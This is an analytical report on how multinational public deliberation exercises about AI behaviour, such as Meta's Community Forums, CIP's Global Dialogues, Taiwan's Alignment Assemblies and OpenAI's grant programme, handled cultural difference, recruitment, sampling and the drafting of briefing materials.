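# How multinational AI deliberation exercises handled cultural difference in practice

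## The four programmes and what a reasoning norm is

Public deliberation is a form of consultation in which people learn about a question and discuss it with others before answering. Governments have used it for years, often through citizens' assemblies, to bring public opinion into policy. Since 2022, companies, ministries and non-profit organisations have used it to ask members of the public how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave, such as whether a chatbot must disclose that it is a chatbot or how much it should remember about its user. Because AI products cross borders easily, some organisers recruited participants in many countries at once.

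People in different countries may disagree about how to hold an argument as well as about chatbots. They may differ on who should speak, what makes a reason good, and when a group can claim to have reached a view. Organisers have to settle these points before anyone takes part, and their choices then apply to every participant. Four programmes have had to make these choices: Meta's Community Forums, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants.

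### Who ran the programmes, and why

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started first. In 2022 Meta and a consultancy, the Behavioral Insights Team, piloted three online assemblies about climate posts that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers could debunk. More than 250 Facebook users from five countries heard from experts, discussed the problem over three days and voted on four options, from doing nothing to prohibiting the posts. That November, *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) announced the forums as a new way to decide some of Meta's most difficult questions.

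The next forum, in December 2022, was far bigger and addressed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the industry's name for shared virtual-reality spaces. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, speaking 23 languages, spent a weekend considering 56 policy proposals. The lab, a university research group, has worked with Meta on every forum since.

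AI became the subject in October 2023, when participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about chatbots. A year later Meta moved on to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, and to India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. One declared aim, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, was to carry public input beyond the Global North. Two forums followed in November 2025, both in India and the United States. One dealt with AI wearables such as camera glasses. The other, on AI agents, brought in Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as well as Meta. (The forums' ordinal numbers are best ignored. Stanford calls the 2023 forum the second and the Behavioral Insights Team calls it the third.)

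Meta treats the results as advice. Broxmeyer, writing as Meta's governance director, described the 2023 forum in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* as a complement to what the company hears from academics, experts and other stakeholders. But Meta credits the metaverse forum with contributing directly to one product change, the addition of mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds.

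The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation, launched Global Dialogues at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. About every two months, it consults some 1,000 people from around 70 countries. CIP started the programme because, according to *Global Dialogues*, a small fraction of the people whom AI will affect make the decisions about it, which is a recipe for blind spots and monoculture. CIP's published totals for 2025 do not agree. *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, while the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. Rounds of about 1,000 fit the lower figure much better.

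In May 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs began working with CIP to hold Alignment Assemblies, public deliberations on AI in a format that CIP promotes. The ministry wrote in *Alignment Assemblies* that it wanted to help the country reach a consensus on the needs and risks of AI while the government drafted a basic law on AI. At the March 2024 assembly, the ministry asked 447 citizens how to respond to the deepfake advertisements that scammers were running. Audrey Tang, who headed the ministry at the time, has said that Taiwan could not answer the advertisements with top-down censorship.

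In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each build a prototype of a democratic process for deciding what rules AI should follow, and test it with at least 500 participants. OpenAI wrote that no single person, company or country should dictate such decisions. It said it cared less about the answers than about finding better methods of getting them, and that the results would not be binding. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and winning teams with members from 12 countries.

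| Exercise | Date | Organisers | Participants | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forum on climate misinformation | 2022 | Meta, Behavioral Insights Team | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States |
| Community Forum on harassment in the metaverse | December 2022 | Meta, Stanford, Behavioral Insights Team | over 6,300 | 32 countries |
| Community Forum on generative AI (chatbots) | October 2023 | Meta, Stanford, Behavioral Insights Team | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
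| Community Forum on generative AI (agents) | October 2024 | Meta, Stanford | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | November 2025 | Stanford, Meta and five other companies | 503 | India, United States |
| Community Forum on wearables | November 2025 | Meta, Stanford | 550 | India, United States |
| Global Dialogues | from February 2025, about every two months | Collective Intelligence Project | about 1,000 a round | around 70 countries |
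| Alignment Assembly on information integrity | March 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, Stanford | 447 | Taiwan |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | May 2023 to January 2024 | OpenAI, ten grant teams | at least 500 required per team | varied by team |

The published counts contain small discrepancies that do not affect the overall account. For example, Meta gives 6,488 for the metaverse forum, and Stanford rounded 887 up to roughly 1,000 when it announced the 2024 results.

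The overlap in the organisers' column matters more. Stanford's lab worked on both Meta's forums and Taiwan's assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) partnered with both Taiwan and OpenAI. It also advised the Industry-Wide Forum and gave it the findings of CIP's own sixth round, according to CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. So if a procedure used in Taipei resembles one used in São Paulo, the most likely explanation is that the same few people supplied both, and the resemblance is not good evidence that Taiwanese and Brazilians separately arrived at the same idea of a good discussion.

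### The three methods

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a representative sample and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss a list of proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then take the survey again. The results are the second set of answers and how they changed from the first. In the polls for Meta and Taiwan, the groups met by video on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which uses software to moderate discussions. Researchers usually add a control group that takes only the two surveys. In 2023 the control group had 1,108 members, and Stanford used it to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of anything else people had read about AI that month.

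In a collective dialogue, participants type answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers, usually on a commercial platform called Remesh. CIP finds its participants through Prolific, which recruits people for online research, and a session lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. The result is a list of statements in participants' own words, each with its level of support. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, has published some of these statements. One participant wrote of an AI system, "She understood exactly what I meant", and 34 participants agreed.

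Polis is open-source software with a similar starting point. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the program then puts participants who voted alike into opinion groups. These groups need not match any country, language or culture. OpenAI listed Polis among the inspirations for its grant programme.

The methods differ in who writes the statements that participants judge. In a Deliberative Poll, the proposals are written before participants arrive, and participants rate them. In a collective dialogue or on Polis, participants write at least some of the statements that others judge. However, they take part mostly by reading and voting, and have much less conversation than participants in a Deliberative Poll.

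### Three meanings of "global"

Organisers and journalists call many of these exercises global, and the word covers three quite different designs.

Meta's 2023 forum was a set of parallel national deliberations. Participants talked only with others from their own country, in Portuguese, German, Spanish or English, and researchers compared the countries only in their tables of results. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, say readers should regard the forum as "four independent deliberations" because Stanford's polling partner recruited the samples independently. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's news page nonetheless promoted the forum as a "multinational Deliberative Poll" that showed what "the global public" thinks. The wearables forum had the same design, but the lab's *AI Wearables* describes it as two national polls.

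Global Dialogues is one pooled international conversation. Someone in Kenya can vote on a sentence that someone in Chile wrote a minute or an hour earlier, with software translating between them. That is much closer to what most people would picture when they hear "global". But a thousand people from 70 countries is only about 14 per country, too few to estimate what people in a country think, let alone those in one region or religious minority within it.

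The 2022 metaverse forum falls somewhere between the two. Stanford merged the answers into single worldwide figures, weighted to represent the world's social media users (China was the main gap). But the discussions took place by live video in 23 languages, so most participants probably couldn't have talked to most of the others.

The remaining design is a process built within one society. Taiwan's assembly is the clearest case, since everyone in it lived under the same government and was exposed to the same many fake advertisements. Most of OpenAI's grant projects also worked within one society, although the programme as a whole was global. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held focus groups there and had trouble transcribing Tagalog. The Collective Dialogues team worked with Americans and looked for policies that Democrats, Republicans and independents would all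 support, so it had to bridge a partisan divide.

Each design treats cultural difference differently. Parallel deliberations show it as a gap between national averages, which might reflect culture but might also reflect the samples or the translations. In a pooled conversation, people from different places meet, but one organiser sets the terms for all of them. A process built within one society can follow local habits of discussion closely, but it doesn't show how people elsewhere would have reasoned.

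### Reasoning norms

A reasoning norm is a rule, stated or built into a procedure, about what counts as a good contribution, a good reason or a valid group conclusion. Every meeting has some, and they are easiest to notice when two people follow different ones.

Speaking for oneself is a norm about how people contribute. At the 2025 wearables forum, participants rated proposals written in the first person singular, such as "I think I should control when AI is processing my environment". A woman who would rather report what her family or congregation holds can do so in the discussion, but in the survey she has to convert it into an "I think" and a number. The platform also prompts people who have not volunteered to talk, which mildly corrects anyone who is keeping quiet out of respect for an older speaker.

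Weighing pros against cons is a reasoning norm. Stanford's proposals come with arguments on both sides, and participants work through them. This is a sensible way to think about a policy, but people also settle questions by precedent, by asking someone whose judgement they trust, or by telling the story of what happened to a neighbour. The organisers have left some room for these approaches, since Meta invites participants to draw on their own "lived experience" along with the briefing materials. But Stanford applied the same norm when it evaluated its own work. After the metaverse forum it asked participants whether the platform had "tried to make sure that opposing arguments were considered", and 73% thought so. This shows that participants saw the norm in operation, but not whether they would have chosen it.

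Treating the count of individual judgements as the group's view is a norm about conclusions. In the metaverse forum, support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Each person answered alone and researchers added up the answers, so no group had to agree on anything. Tang describes a different rule for Taiwan's assembly, where participants sat at virtual tables of ten and had to convince the other nine before an idea could go any further. Under that rule one person who disagrees can stop an idea, while in a count that person only lowers the percentage slightly. Taiwan used both rules, because its assembly was also a Deliberative Poll. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, records that 436 of the 447 participants completed the surveys before and after.

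Some of these norms are written down, so readers can quote and dispute them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), reporting on the American half of the wearables forum, wrote that the platform moderated discussions to allow equal opportunities to speak and consideration of pros and cons. A footnote in OpenAI's call for proposals defined successful deliberation as participants reaching more consensus, understanding their differences more deeply, or both. Chang and colleagues argued that an opinion that did not shift in the 2023 forum deserves attention because its holders had heard the counter-arguments and kept it, which is a view about what gives an opinion its standing.

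Other norms have to be inferred from what participants were able to do. Stanford's survey made a group's view the sum of its members' private ratings, so nobody there needed to write that norm down. Such inferences are weaker evidence of what organisers believed. Organisers may use a speaking queue because they believe everyone deserves an equal turn, or because ten people on a video call would otherwise talk over each other. But the inferences are good evidence of what participants had to do, which matters more to someone whose habits of discussion differ from the organisers'.

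Organisers' descriptions of their exercises can also differ from what they do. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) describes Global Dialogues as unlike conventional surveys, because participants give considered judgements after encountering trade-offs and disagreement. Yet when a reader of its blog asked how one set of findings was produced, CIP replied that it had "surveyed 1000 participants". That may only have been shorthand, but reading other people's sentences for half an hour and voting on them is much less than most people would expect from the word "deliberation".

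## Choosing countries and recruiting participants

Organisers of multinational AI deliberations have picked countries and then paid a survey company to find residents willing to take part. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots has the fullest public record of this process, with counts at every stage.

### Who came to Meta's 2023 forum

Meta picked Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Chang and colleagues describe as countries with a large number of Meta users. This is a sensible criterion for a company that wants advice about its own products, but it produced a fairly narrow set. Three of the four countries are rich, and Christianity has historically been the main religion in all four.

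The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in panels, which are made up of people who have signed up to answer its surveys online. It gave panel members a baseline survey, then asked whether they would like to join online discussions and would share their email addresses with Stanford. About a third said yes. Most of them received an invitation to the forum, and the rest went into the control group. The organisers had hoped for 200 participants from each country and got nearly twice as many.

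| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the baseline survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among the invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Average age of participants | 38.7 | 51.6 | 46.3 | 47.0 | |
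| Participants over 54 | 19.0% | 52.0% | 32.6% | 37.7% | |
| Participants with some tertiary education | 22.9% | no data | 54.1% | 68.5% | |

Brazilians were the most interested when YouGov first asked (38% expressed interest, against 30% of Germans) but the least likely to attend. In the control group, which only had to complete a second questionnaire, 77% of Brazilians did so, about the same share as in Spain, so the obstacle was probably the weekend of video calls. People with weekend shifts, a patchy connection or no quiet room would have struggled to attend, and they are more likely to be poor. The counts are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

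The national groups that assembled differed considerably in age and education. Over half the Germans were older than 54, compared with a fifth of the Brazilians. More than two thirds of the Americans had attended college or university, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Brazilians. The German survey recorded only schooling, but 65% of the German participants had the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that qualifies people for university.

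### How weighting works and where it stops

Pollsters deal with lopsided samples by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. YouGov used a procedure called raking. If women over 54 make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of the sample, for example, each of them counts double. YouGov made this adjustment for every combination of age and sex, then a similar one for education. The second adjustment slightly throws off the first, so the software alternates between them until the sample matches the population on both. In the United States, YouGov also weighted by race.

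The Brazilian figures give an idea of how heavily the sample was weighted. In one table, Chang and colleagues report that 7.7% of Brazilian participants had no more than primary schooling. In a later table, the share is 21.7%. The second table is probably weighted. If so, about 26 people were weighted to represent 73, so each counted nearly three times.

Counting the 26 three times works only if they think like the many Brazilians with the same schooling who did not take part. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because they had joined an online survey panel, shared an email address and spent a weekend discussing chatbots by video. If they were unusually fond of technology, the extra weight makes the error bigger.

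Prior use of AI is a more general concern. About 60% of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues found that where users and non-users disagreed, non-users were generally more cautious. The weights accounted for age, sex and education, but not for experience with chatbots. If chatbot users were overrepresented, they would have skewed the results towards permissive answers, and the weighting would not have corrected most of that bias.

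Weighting also doesn't make countries comparable with one another. YouGov matched each sample to its own national population, and Germany's population is older than Brazil's. In what appear to be the weighted figures, 51% of the Germans are over 54, compared with 19% of the Brazilians. Matching samples this way is right for finding out what Germans think, but a gap between the German and Brazilian averages may partly reflect age rather than culture.

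Chang and colleagues are more confident. They write that the results are weighted and "therefore" generalise to the population of each country. They also offer a check, which is to compare the participants' opinions before the forum with those of the control group. In Brazil, Spain and the United States the two groups differed significantly on three proposals, two and one. With 36 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences, so these three countries pass easily. Germany did worse, with differences on 13 of the 36. Germans who came were cooler than the control group towards letting people use chatbots for romance, for instance, rating the idea 3.8 out of 10 against 4.8. (Chang and colleagues point out that the two German groups at least fell on the same side of the scale each time.)

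However, everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in the forum, so the comparison tests only the last stage of recruitment, when some interested people came and others didn't. It can't show whether interested people resemble the 10,868 who took the baseline survey and did not express interest, let alone people who would never join a panel. The control group is still useful for isolating the effect of the discussions, but it is fairly weak evidence that the participants represented their countries.

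### Meta's other forums

For the 2022 metaverse forum, Stanford and Meta chose a different target population, the world's social media users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 14 survey companies recruited the sample across nine regions. Because of how the population was defined, the sample did not need to include people without internet access. That is reasonable for a question about virtual-reality spaces, since the rules would mostly apply to people who are online anyway. The sample supports claims about "people around the world" much less well, and the lab made that sort of claim too when it recommended the design for climate change and other worldwide problems.

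Each of the 14 companies has its own panels and ways of persuading people to join a study. With about 200 participants per country on average, a difference between two countries' results might partly come from using different companies to recruit.

For the October 2024 forum on AI agents, Meta changed its reason for choosing countries. It chose India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa because it wanted regions "historically underrepresented in discussions about innovation" (Meta, 2024). Chang and colleagues again treat the samples as independent, and they report 1,033 people in the control group and 887 who deliberated, an average of about 177 deliberators per country. Even if YouGov could draw 177 Indians purely at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

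It is less clear which population these 887 people were meant to represent. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the forum as gathering feedback from "Meta's users" and in the next sentence gives conclusions about what "the public in these regions" supports. The two populations overlap heavily in Germany but not in Nigeria, where far fewer people are online and those outside Meta's user base are disproportionately rural and poor. Neither Meta's page nor the summary by Chang and colleagues states a sampling frame (the list or pool recruiters pick people from) or a turnout rate, both of which a reader would need to choose between the two descriptions.

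The two November 2025 forums added no new countries. Meta's four forums on AI have included participants from nine countries, none of them in East or Southeast Asia.

A survey that asks less of people can reach a wider range of them. For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the United Nations Development Programme worked with the polling agency GeoPoll, which interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mainly by telephone. In some countries it dialled random numbers and set quotas for age, gender and education. A random call can reach a farmer who has never heard of an online panel, but a telephone interviewer can't bring that farmer into a weekend-long video discussion with nine other people. Organisers who insist on group discussion therefore have a narrower range of people they can recruit.

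Recruitment for these forums also built in some assumptions about how people reason. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of discussions on Stanford's platform, reports that polling firms recruit individuals, organisers pay them for their time, and participants are randomly assigned to rooms of typically 5 to 12. Random assignment is good experimental practice and keeps friends from voting as a bloc, but it also means that everyone deliberates as an individual among strangers. People who are used to settling difficult questions with their family or congregation have to do without them from the start.

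### Regional quotas in Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had a harder task than Meta because it wanted one sample to represent the whole world. Prolific, the online research platform, designed the recruitment. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes the method. It is a case study written for Prolific's website, and it also advertises the company's services.

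Prolific grouped countries into regions and gave each region a quota equal to its share of the world's population. In regions where it already had plenty of members, it divided the places further by country and sex. In regions that were hard to reach, people from any country in the region could take a place, first come, first served. Staff monitored recruitment during fieldwork, and when a group filled slowly, they advertised the study to it again, sent members direct messages and redistributed the remaining places.

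Banks gives the example of Southeast Asia, which has 8.5% of the world's people and so would get 85 places in a sample of 1,000. Even if those 85 people were a random sample of the region, the margin of error would be close to 11 points. A finding that half of Southeast Asians favour something would be compatible with a true figure from about 39% to 61%.

The participants are not a random sample. Under the first-come rule, Filipinos and Malaysians could fill all 85 of the region's places, leaving none for people from Indonesia, Vietnam or Thailand. Banks does not list which regions used the rule. The rule also favours people who check the site often, who are likely to be experienced survey-takers with a steady internet connection.

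With the average of about 14 people, a single country's results would have a margin of error of 26 percentage points even under ideal conditions. Most countries would have fewer than 14 people in a proportional sample. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would get about 175 places, while many countries would get two or three.

CIP nonetheless told a reader of its blog that the participants were "a stratified representative sample". The sample was stratified, but whether it was representative depends on how closely the participants matched the world's population. Two people inside the project have since measured this.

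### How close the samples came

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) audits the first seven Global Dialogues. The index's website lists Hadfield and Konya's affiliations as CIP and Remesh, the company whose platform hosts the dialogues (Hadfield and Konya, 2025). The numbers they published are easier to trust because they are unflattering to a project the two are connected to.

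Their index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*. The score is 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|, summed over all groups, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. If half the world's population is female, a sample with 60% women scores 0.9, because a tenth of the participants would have to be replaced to match the population.

| Groups compared | Average score over seven rounds | Best realistic score with 1,000 people |
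|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | |
| Continent | 0.83 | |
| Region (22 UN subregions) | 0.76 | |
| Country | 0.60 | |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, sex and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

A thousand people cannot fill thousands of small groups in exact proportion, so the right-hand column shows the highest attainable score. The dialogues reached only about half of that score for religion and less than half for the other two combinations.

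The score for continents is the most surprising. Prolific set regional quotas to give each part of the world its proper share, yet about 17 in every 100 participants would have to come from a different continent to achieve that. Any differences between Prolific's regions and the UN's would hardly matter at the scale of continents. The quotas evidently did not hold, and one likely reason is the redistribution of leftover places. The score also fell from 0.88 in the fourth round to 0.80 in the seventh. The number of countries ranged from about 55 to 65, somewhat below the 70 that CIP advertises.

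CIP could partly fix this by weighting, but Hadfield and Konya show that weighting makes the estimate noisier, because when a few people count for many, so do their individual quirks. Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect, which here is Σ *q*²/*p*, where *q* is a group's share of the population and *p* is its share of the sample. If rural people are half the population but a tenth of the sample, the design effect is about 2.8, and 1,000 respondents give an estimate only as precise as 360 randomly chosen ones would. If a group has no respondents at all, *p* is zero and weighting cannot recover its opinions.

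Weighting participants to match each country's actual urban-rural split produced an average design effect of 11.4. An average round had 1,075 participants, but after weighting, its results were only about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 96 people. This raised the margin of error from 3 percentage points to 10. Hadfield and Konya attribute the large design effect to severe underrepresentation of rural people.

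They also give an effective sample of 189 for weighting by country, sex and age, which may be too low. The design effect they report, 3.04, alone would reduce the effective sample to about 350. The rest of the drop comes from respondents they excluded because they couldn't match them to a population group. By their formula, this would be nearly half of the sample, which is oddly high for a survey that records everyone's country, sex and age. Mismatched categories may explain some of it. If so, the 0.34 in the table is also too low. The rural result doesn't have this problem, since almost every respondent matched a group there.

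Large academic surveys recruit more people from fewer countries than the dialogues do. The World Values Survey, which uses probability sampling, averages about 57,600 respondents a round from about 40 countries. It scores only 0.20 on country, sex and age, below the dialogues, because whole countries are missing, but its effective sample is 5,695. Global Dialogues is better for hearing a few voices from many places, but it is not a good source for what people in a single country, such as Nigeria, think.

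### People who are not online

OpenAI reported that most of its ten grant teams also had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, the gap between people with good internet access and people without it. The recruitment platforms that OpenAI consulted mostly lacked reach among people without good access. Some teams found that the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave.

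The people missing from these samples are probably less comfortable with AI than those who took part. Chang and colleagues' finding that non-users were cautious fits this pattern. There are exceptions, since the Germans who attended Meta's forum were warier of several proposals than the Germans in the control group. But if a company recruits people online and reports that the public is comfortable with a new AI feature, the figure is probably a little too high.

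Quotas for age and sex do not remove this kind of error. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares two samples of American adults who answered the same questions about AI in late 2024, 1,510 from Prolific and 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos. The Prolific sample used the company's "Representative Sample" option, which set quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation, and it matched the census closely on age and sex. Its answers still differed substantially from those of the nationally representative Ipsos sample. Prolific had much less control over a first-come sample in a region where it has few members, so the answers from there were probably no more accurate.

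Money and convenience explain much of the reliance on such platforms. The Collective Dialogues team chose the United States as its target public and recruited more than 1,500 people per topic through Prolific, in proportions that matched the census (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). It paid them $12 to $15 an hour, and a whole run cost about $10,000. Around 90% of recruits finished their session. At that price, no team could have reached 1,500 people in villages without broadband. The team found its experts through the facilitators' personal networks instead. Ubuntu-AI, another grant team, tried to attract African creatives by building a way to pay them for their contributions.

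These exercises leave out people in rich countries as well as poor ones, such as a retired cleaner in Leipzig who does not use email. *Towards the study of world misinformation* makes the same point about research on false news, which relies on the same platforms. Inequality exists in every society, and samples from sites such as Prolific come mostly from a narrow, digitally literate group.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

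All of these designs treat the country as the basic unit. Meta picked countries, Prolific grouped them into regions, and researchers report results by country. Countries are a sensible unit because governments publish census figures for them, which researchers need to set quotas and compute weights. AI laws also mostly apply within national borders, so a regulator in Brasília can use the opinions of Brazilians specifically.

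Culture is another matter, because many of the differences that shape how people argue lie inside countries. Hadfield and Konya's scores allow a rough estimate of how much the dialogues lose there. Their score for country alone is 0.60, and dividing people into finer groups can only lower it. When they add religion, it falls to 0.50. When they add nothing more than whether a person lives in a town or in the countryside, it falls to 0.42, even though this splits each country into only two groups. So the dialogues capture religious variety within countries rather better than they capture the countryside. (The religion figures come with a caution, since the population data behind them date from 2010.)

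Meta's 2023 forum did not weight by religion, income or first language. Participants in each country deliberated in a single language, so a Catalan speaker took part in Spanish, and an American whose first language is Spanish took part in English. The results counted them as a Spaniard and an American, and could not show whether the Catalan speaker would have argued differently in Catalan or among other Catalan speakers.

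Recruiting from more countries doesn't necessarily make the participants much more varied. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use surveys, includes its own survey of 282 people from Australia, Israel, Chile, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Africa. Of these participants, 57% identified as White and 6% as Asian.

Proportional sampling leaves small peoples with few or no places. With 1,000 places for some eight billion people, each place represents about eight million, so a perfectly proportional sample would include a Māori participant roughly once in every nine or ten rounds. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that this approach rests on a value judgement, that every person on Earth should count equally, and they offer an alternative that uses the square root of each group's population. Under that rule, a country with a hundredth of India's population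 would get a tenth of India's places. This gives small groups a larger share of the places, but the sample as a whole no longer reflects the world's population. Neither rule helps a minority that the organisers did not list as a group.

In every country, the recruiters reached people with an internet connection and some free time, most of whom probably live in towns. A software tester in Lagos and one in São Paulo may have more in common with each other than either has with a farmer a few hours' drive away. The samples could therefore be more alike than the countries are. When participants in nine countries, or in sixty, agree about how a chatbot should behave, some of that agreement may come from how the organisers recruited them.

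## Who wrote the questions and briefing materials

Before anyone spoke in a Community Forum, Meta had chosen the topic, and a few professionals had written the proposals, the background reading and the arguments on each side. Meta says a topic must matter to society and technology, involve hard trade-offs or divide opinion, and be broad enough to affect more than one product. But Meta applies these criteria itself, so a problem that troubles people in Kano or Izmir reaches the agenda only if someone at the company has noticed it.

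In October 2023 the topic was which principles should guide how generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) engages with its users. The event's public page, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* (2023), introduced the topic with a few benefits and risks. Chatbots could make people more efficient, but people could also misuse them, lose jobs to them or come to depend on them. Participants would discuss "how tech companies should develop AI chatbots". Someone who thought companies shouldn't develop them at all could only give individual features low ratings.

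### Who drafted the materials and who checked them

The Behavioral Insights Team says its staff created the educational materials for the 2023 forum. Meta, describing its forums in general, says it develops the materials with Stanford's lab and other outside experts. Chang and colleagues add that a "distinguished Advisory Committee" vetted the briefings. Probably the Behavioral Insights Team wrote most of the text, Meta and Stanford commented on it, and the committee approved it.

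In their account of the design, Chang and colleagues don't name the committee's members or give their nationalities, so readers can't tell whether any Brazilian or Spaniard checked the materials before Brazilian and Spanish participants read them. The three organisations that ran the forum are headquartered in the United States and Britain.

The committee also provided many of the experts who answered participants' questions. This must have made it easier to find panellists who knew the material, but an argument the committee had overlooked in the briefing could easily be missing from the panel too.

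The later forums are even less well documented. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses the lab, mentions that participants in 2024 received background materials and a list of costs and benefits, but not who wrote or vetted them. For the 2025 forum, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names the companies that took part but no committee. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) advised on the agenda, which Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes as complex questions that the AI industry is considering.

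The committee's membership matters because whether a briefing seems balanced depends on which positions people already know about. A briefing that gives equal space to free expression and safety would seem balanced to many Americans. In Saudi Arabia, which took part in 2024, some participants might also have wanted to know what religious scholars think, and a committee with nobody from the region could have left out those views unintentionally.

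The Stanford Woods Institute addressed this worry in a question-and-answer document about a different Deliberative Poll, on climate change. Asked how participants could accept that the experts were neutral, it said that the vetting groups are balanced and evidence-based, and that participants uniformly give the briefings and experts very high ratings. Participants in all four countries also rated Meta's 2023 event at 8 out of 10 or more. These ratings are good evidence that few people felt pushed towards a conclusion, but much weaker evidence that the materials were complete, because people rarely notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

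The briefings were meant to inform participants. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) contrasts the forums with ordinary user surveys, which ask for impressions from people who may not know the subject. Stanford tested whether the 2023 participants had learned anything by asking them five factual questions, all answered in the briefings, before and after the event. On average, the share of correct answers rose by 11 percentage points in Germany, 9 or 10 in Spain and the United States, and less than 4 in Brazil. Afterwards, 60% of the Germans but only 33% of the Brazilians could say that a chatbot hallucinates when it produces false or nonsensical output.

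Differences in education between the national groups may explain part of the gap, although the organisers also showed the briefings as videos. A clumsy translation or unfamiliar examples could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, the Brazilians rated the proposals with less background than the organisers intended.

### Rating options one at a time

In 2023, participants in all four countries received the same 38 proposals with their pros and cons. Chang and colleagues group these proposals under 12 questions. Near the end of each discussion, the small groups wrote questions for the experts, which was the participants' main chance to add to the agenda. In the survey, participants rated most proposals out of ten.

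This procedure assumes that people are in the habit of weighing pros against cons, and that an issue can be divided into options they can judge one by one. It helps people who have never thought about chatbots by giving them an argument to start from, and it shows people with firm opinions the case against their view. It also gives a company answers it can act on.

Separate ratings make it hard to say which option should take priority when two conflict. After the discussions, majorities in every country approved of chatbots that cite only peer-reviewed science or discussions in major press outlets. Majorities also approved of chatbots that rely primarily on global authorities such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and of chatbots that rely primarily on the user's national organisations. No chatbot could do all of this when the sources disagree. In Germany, 84% approved of the global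 authorities and 51% of the national organisations, so at least 35% must have approved of both. They presumably meant that both are decent sources, which is reasonable, but a developer still wouldn't know which to follow when a health ministry contradicts the WHO.

Participants had to pick one of four answers to the question of how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a chatbot. No answer won a majority in any country. If participants had rated each frequency separately, several might well have passed 50%, so the level of agreement measured in a forum depends partly on the answer format.

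The choice of proposals can also shape what people appear to care about. Chang and colleagues print the wording of 36 proposals in their comparison with the control group, and 15 of them concern whether somebody knows about or has agreed to what is happening. For example, participants rated the use of their past conversations "even if the user is not informed", with the user informed, and then with the user informed and able to delete the history. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants valued transparency and consent. This is very likely true, since support was much higher once the user knew. But consent was also the condition the writers varied most often. None of the 36 proposals varied whether the user's family approved or whether the user was a child, so participants could not show that they cared about those things as much or more.

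In the later forums, some of the guiding questions assumed part of the answer. Meta's questions for 2024 included "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?", which assumes that they should. Meta then reported that the public in the five countries broadly supported a vision for personalised AI. Participants could still oppose individual proposals, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) explains that they considered trade-offs about consent, transparency and human-like behaviour. Even so, "Do you want AI agents to act before you ask?" would have been a fairer starting question. For the forum on wearables, Meta asked how expectations of privacy would evolve as the devices become more common, but it also asked the much more open question of who should decide the rules.

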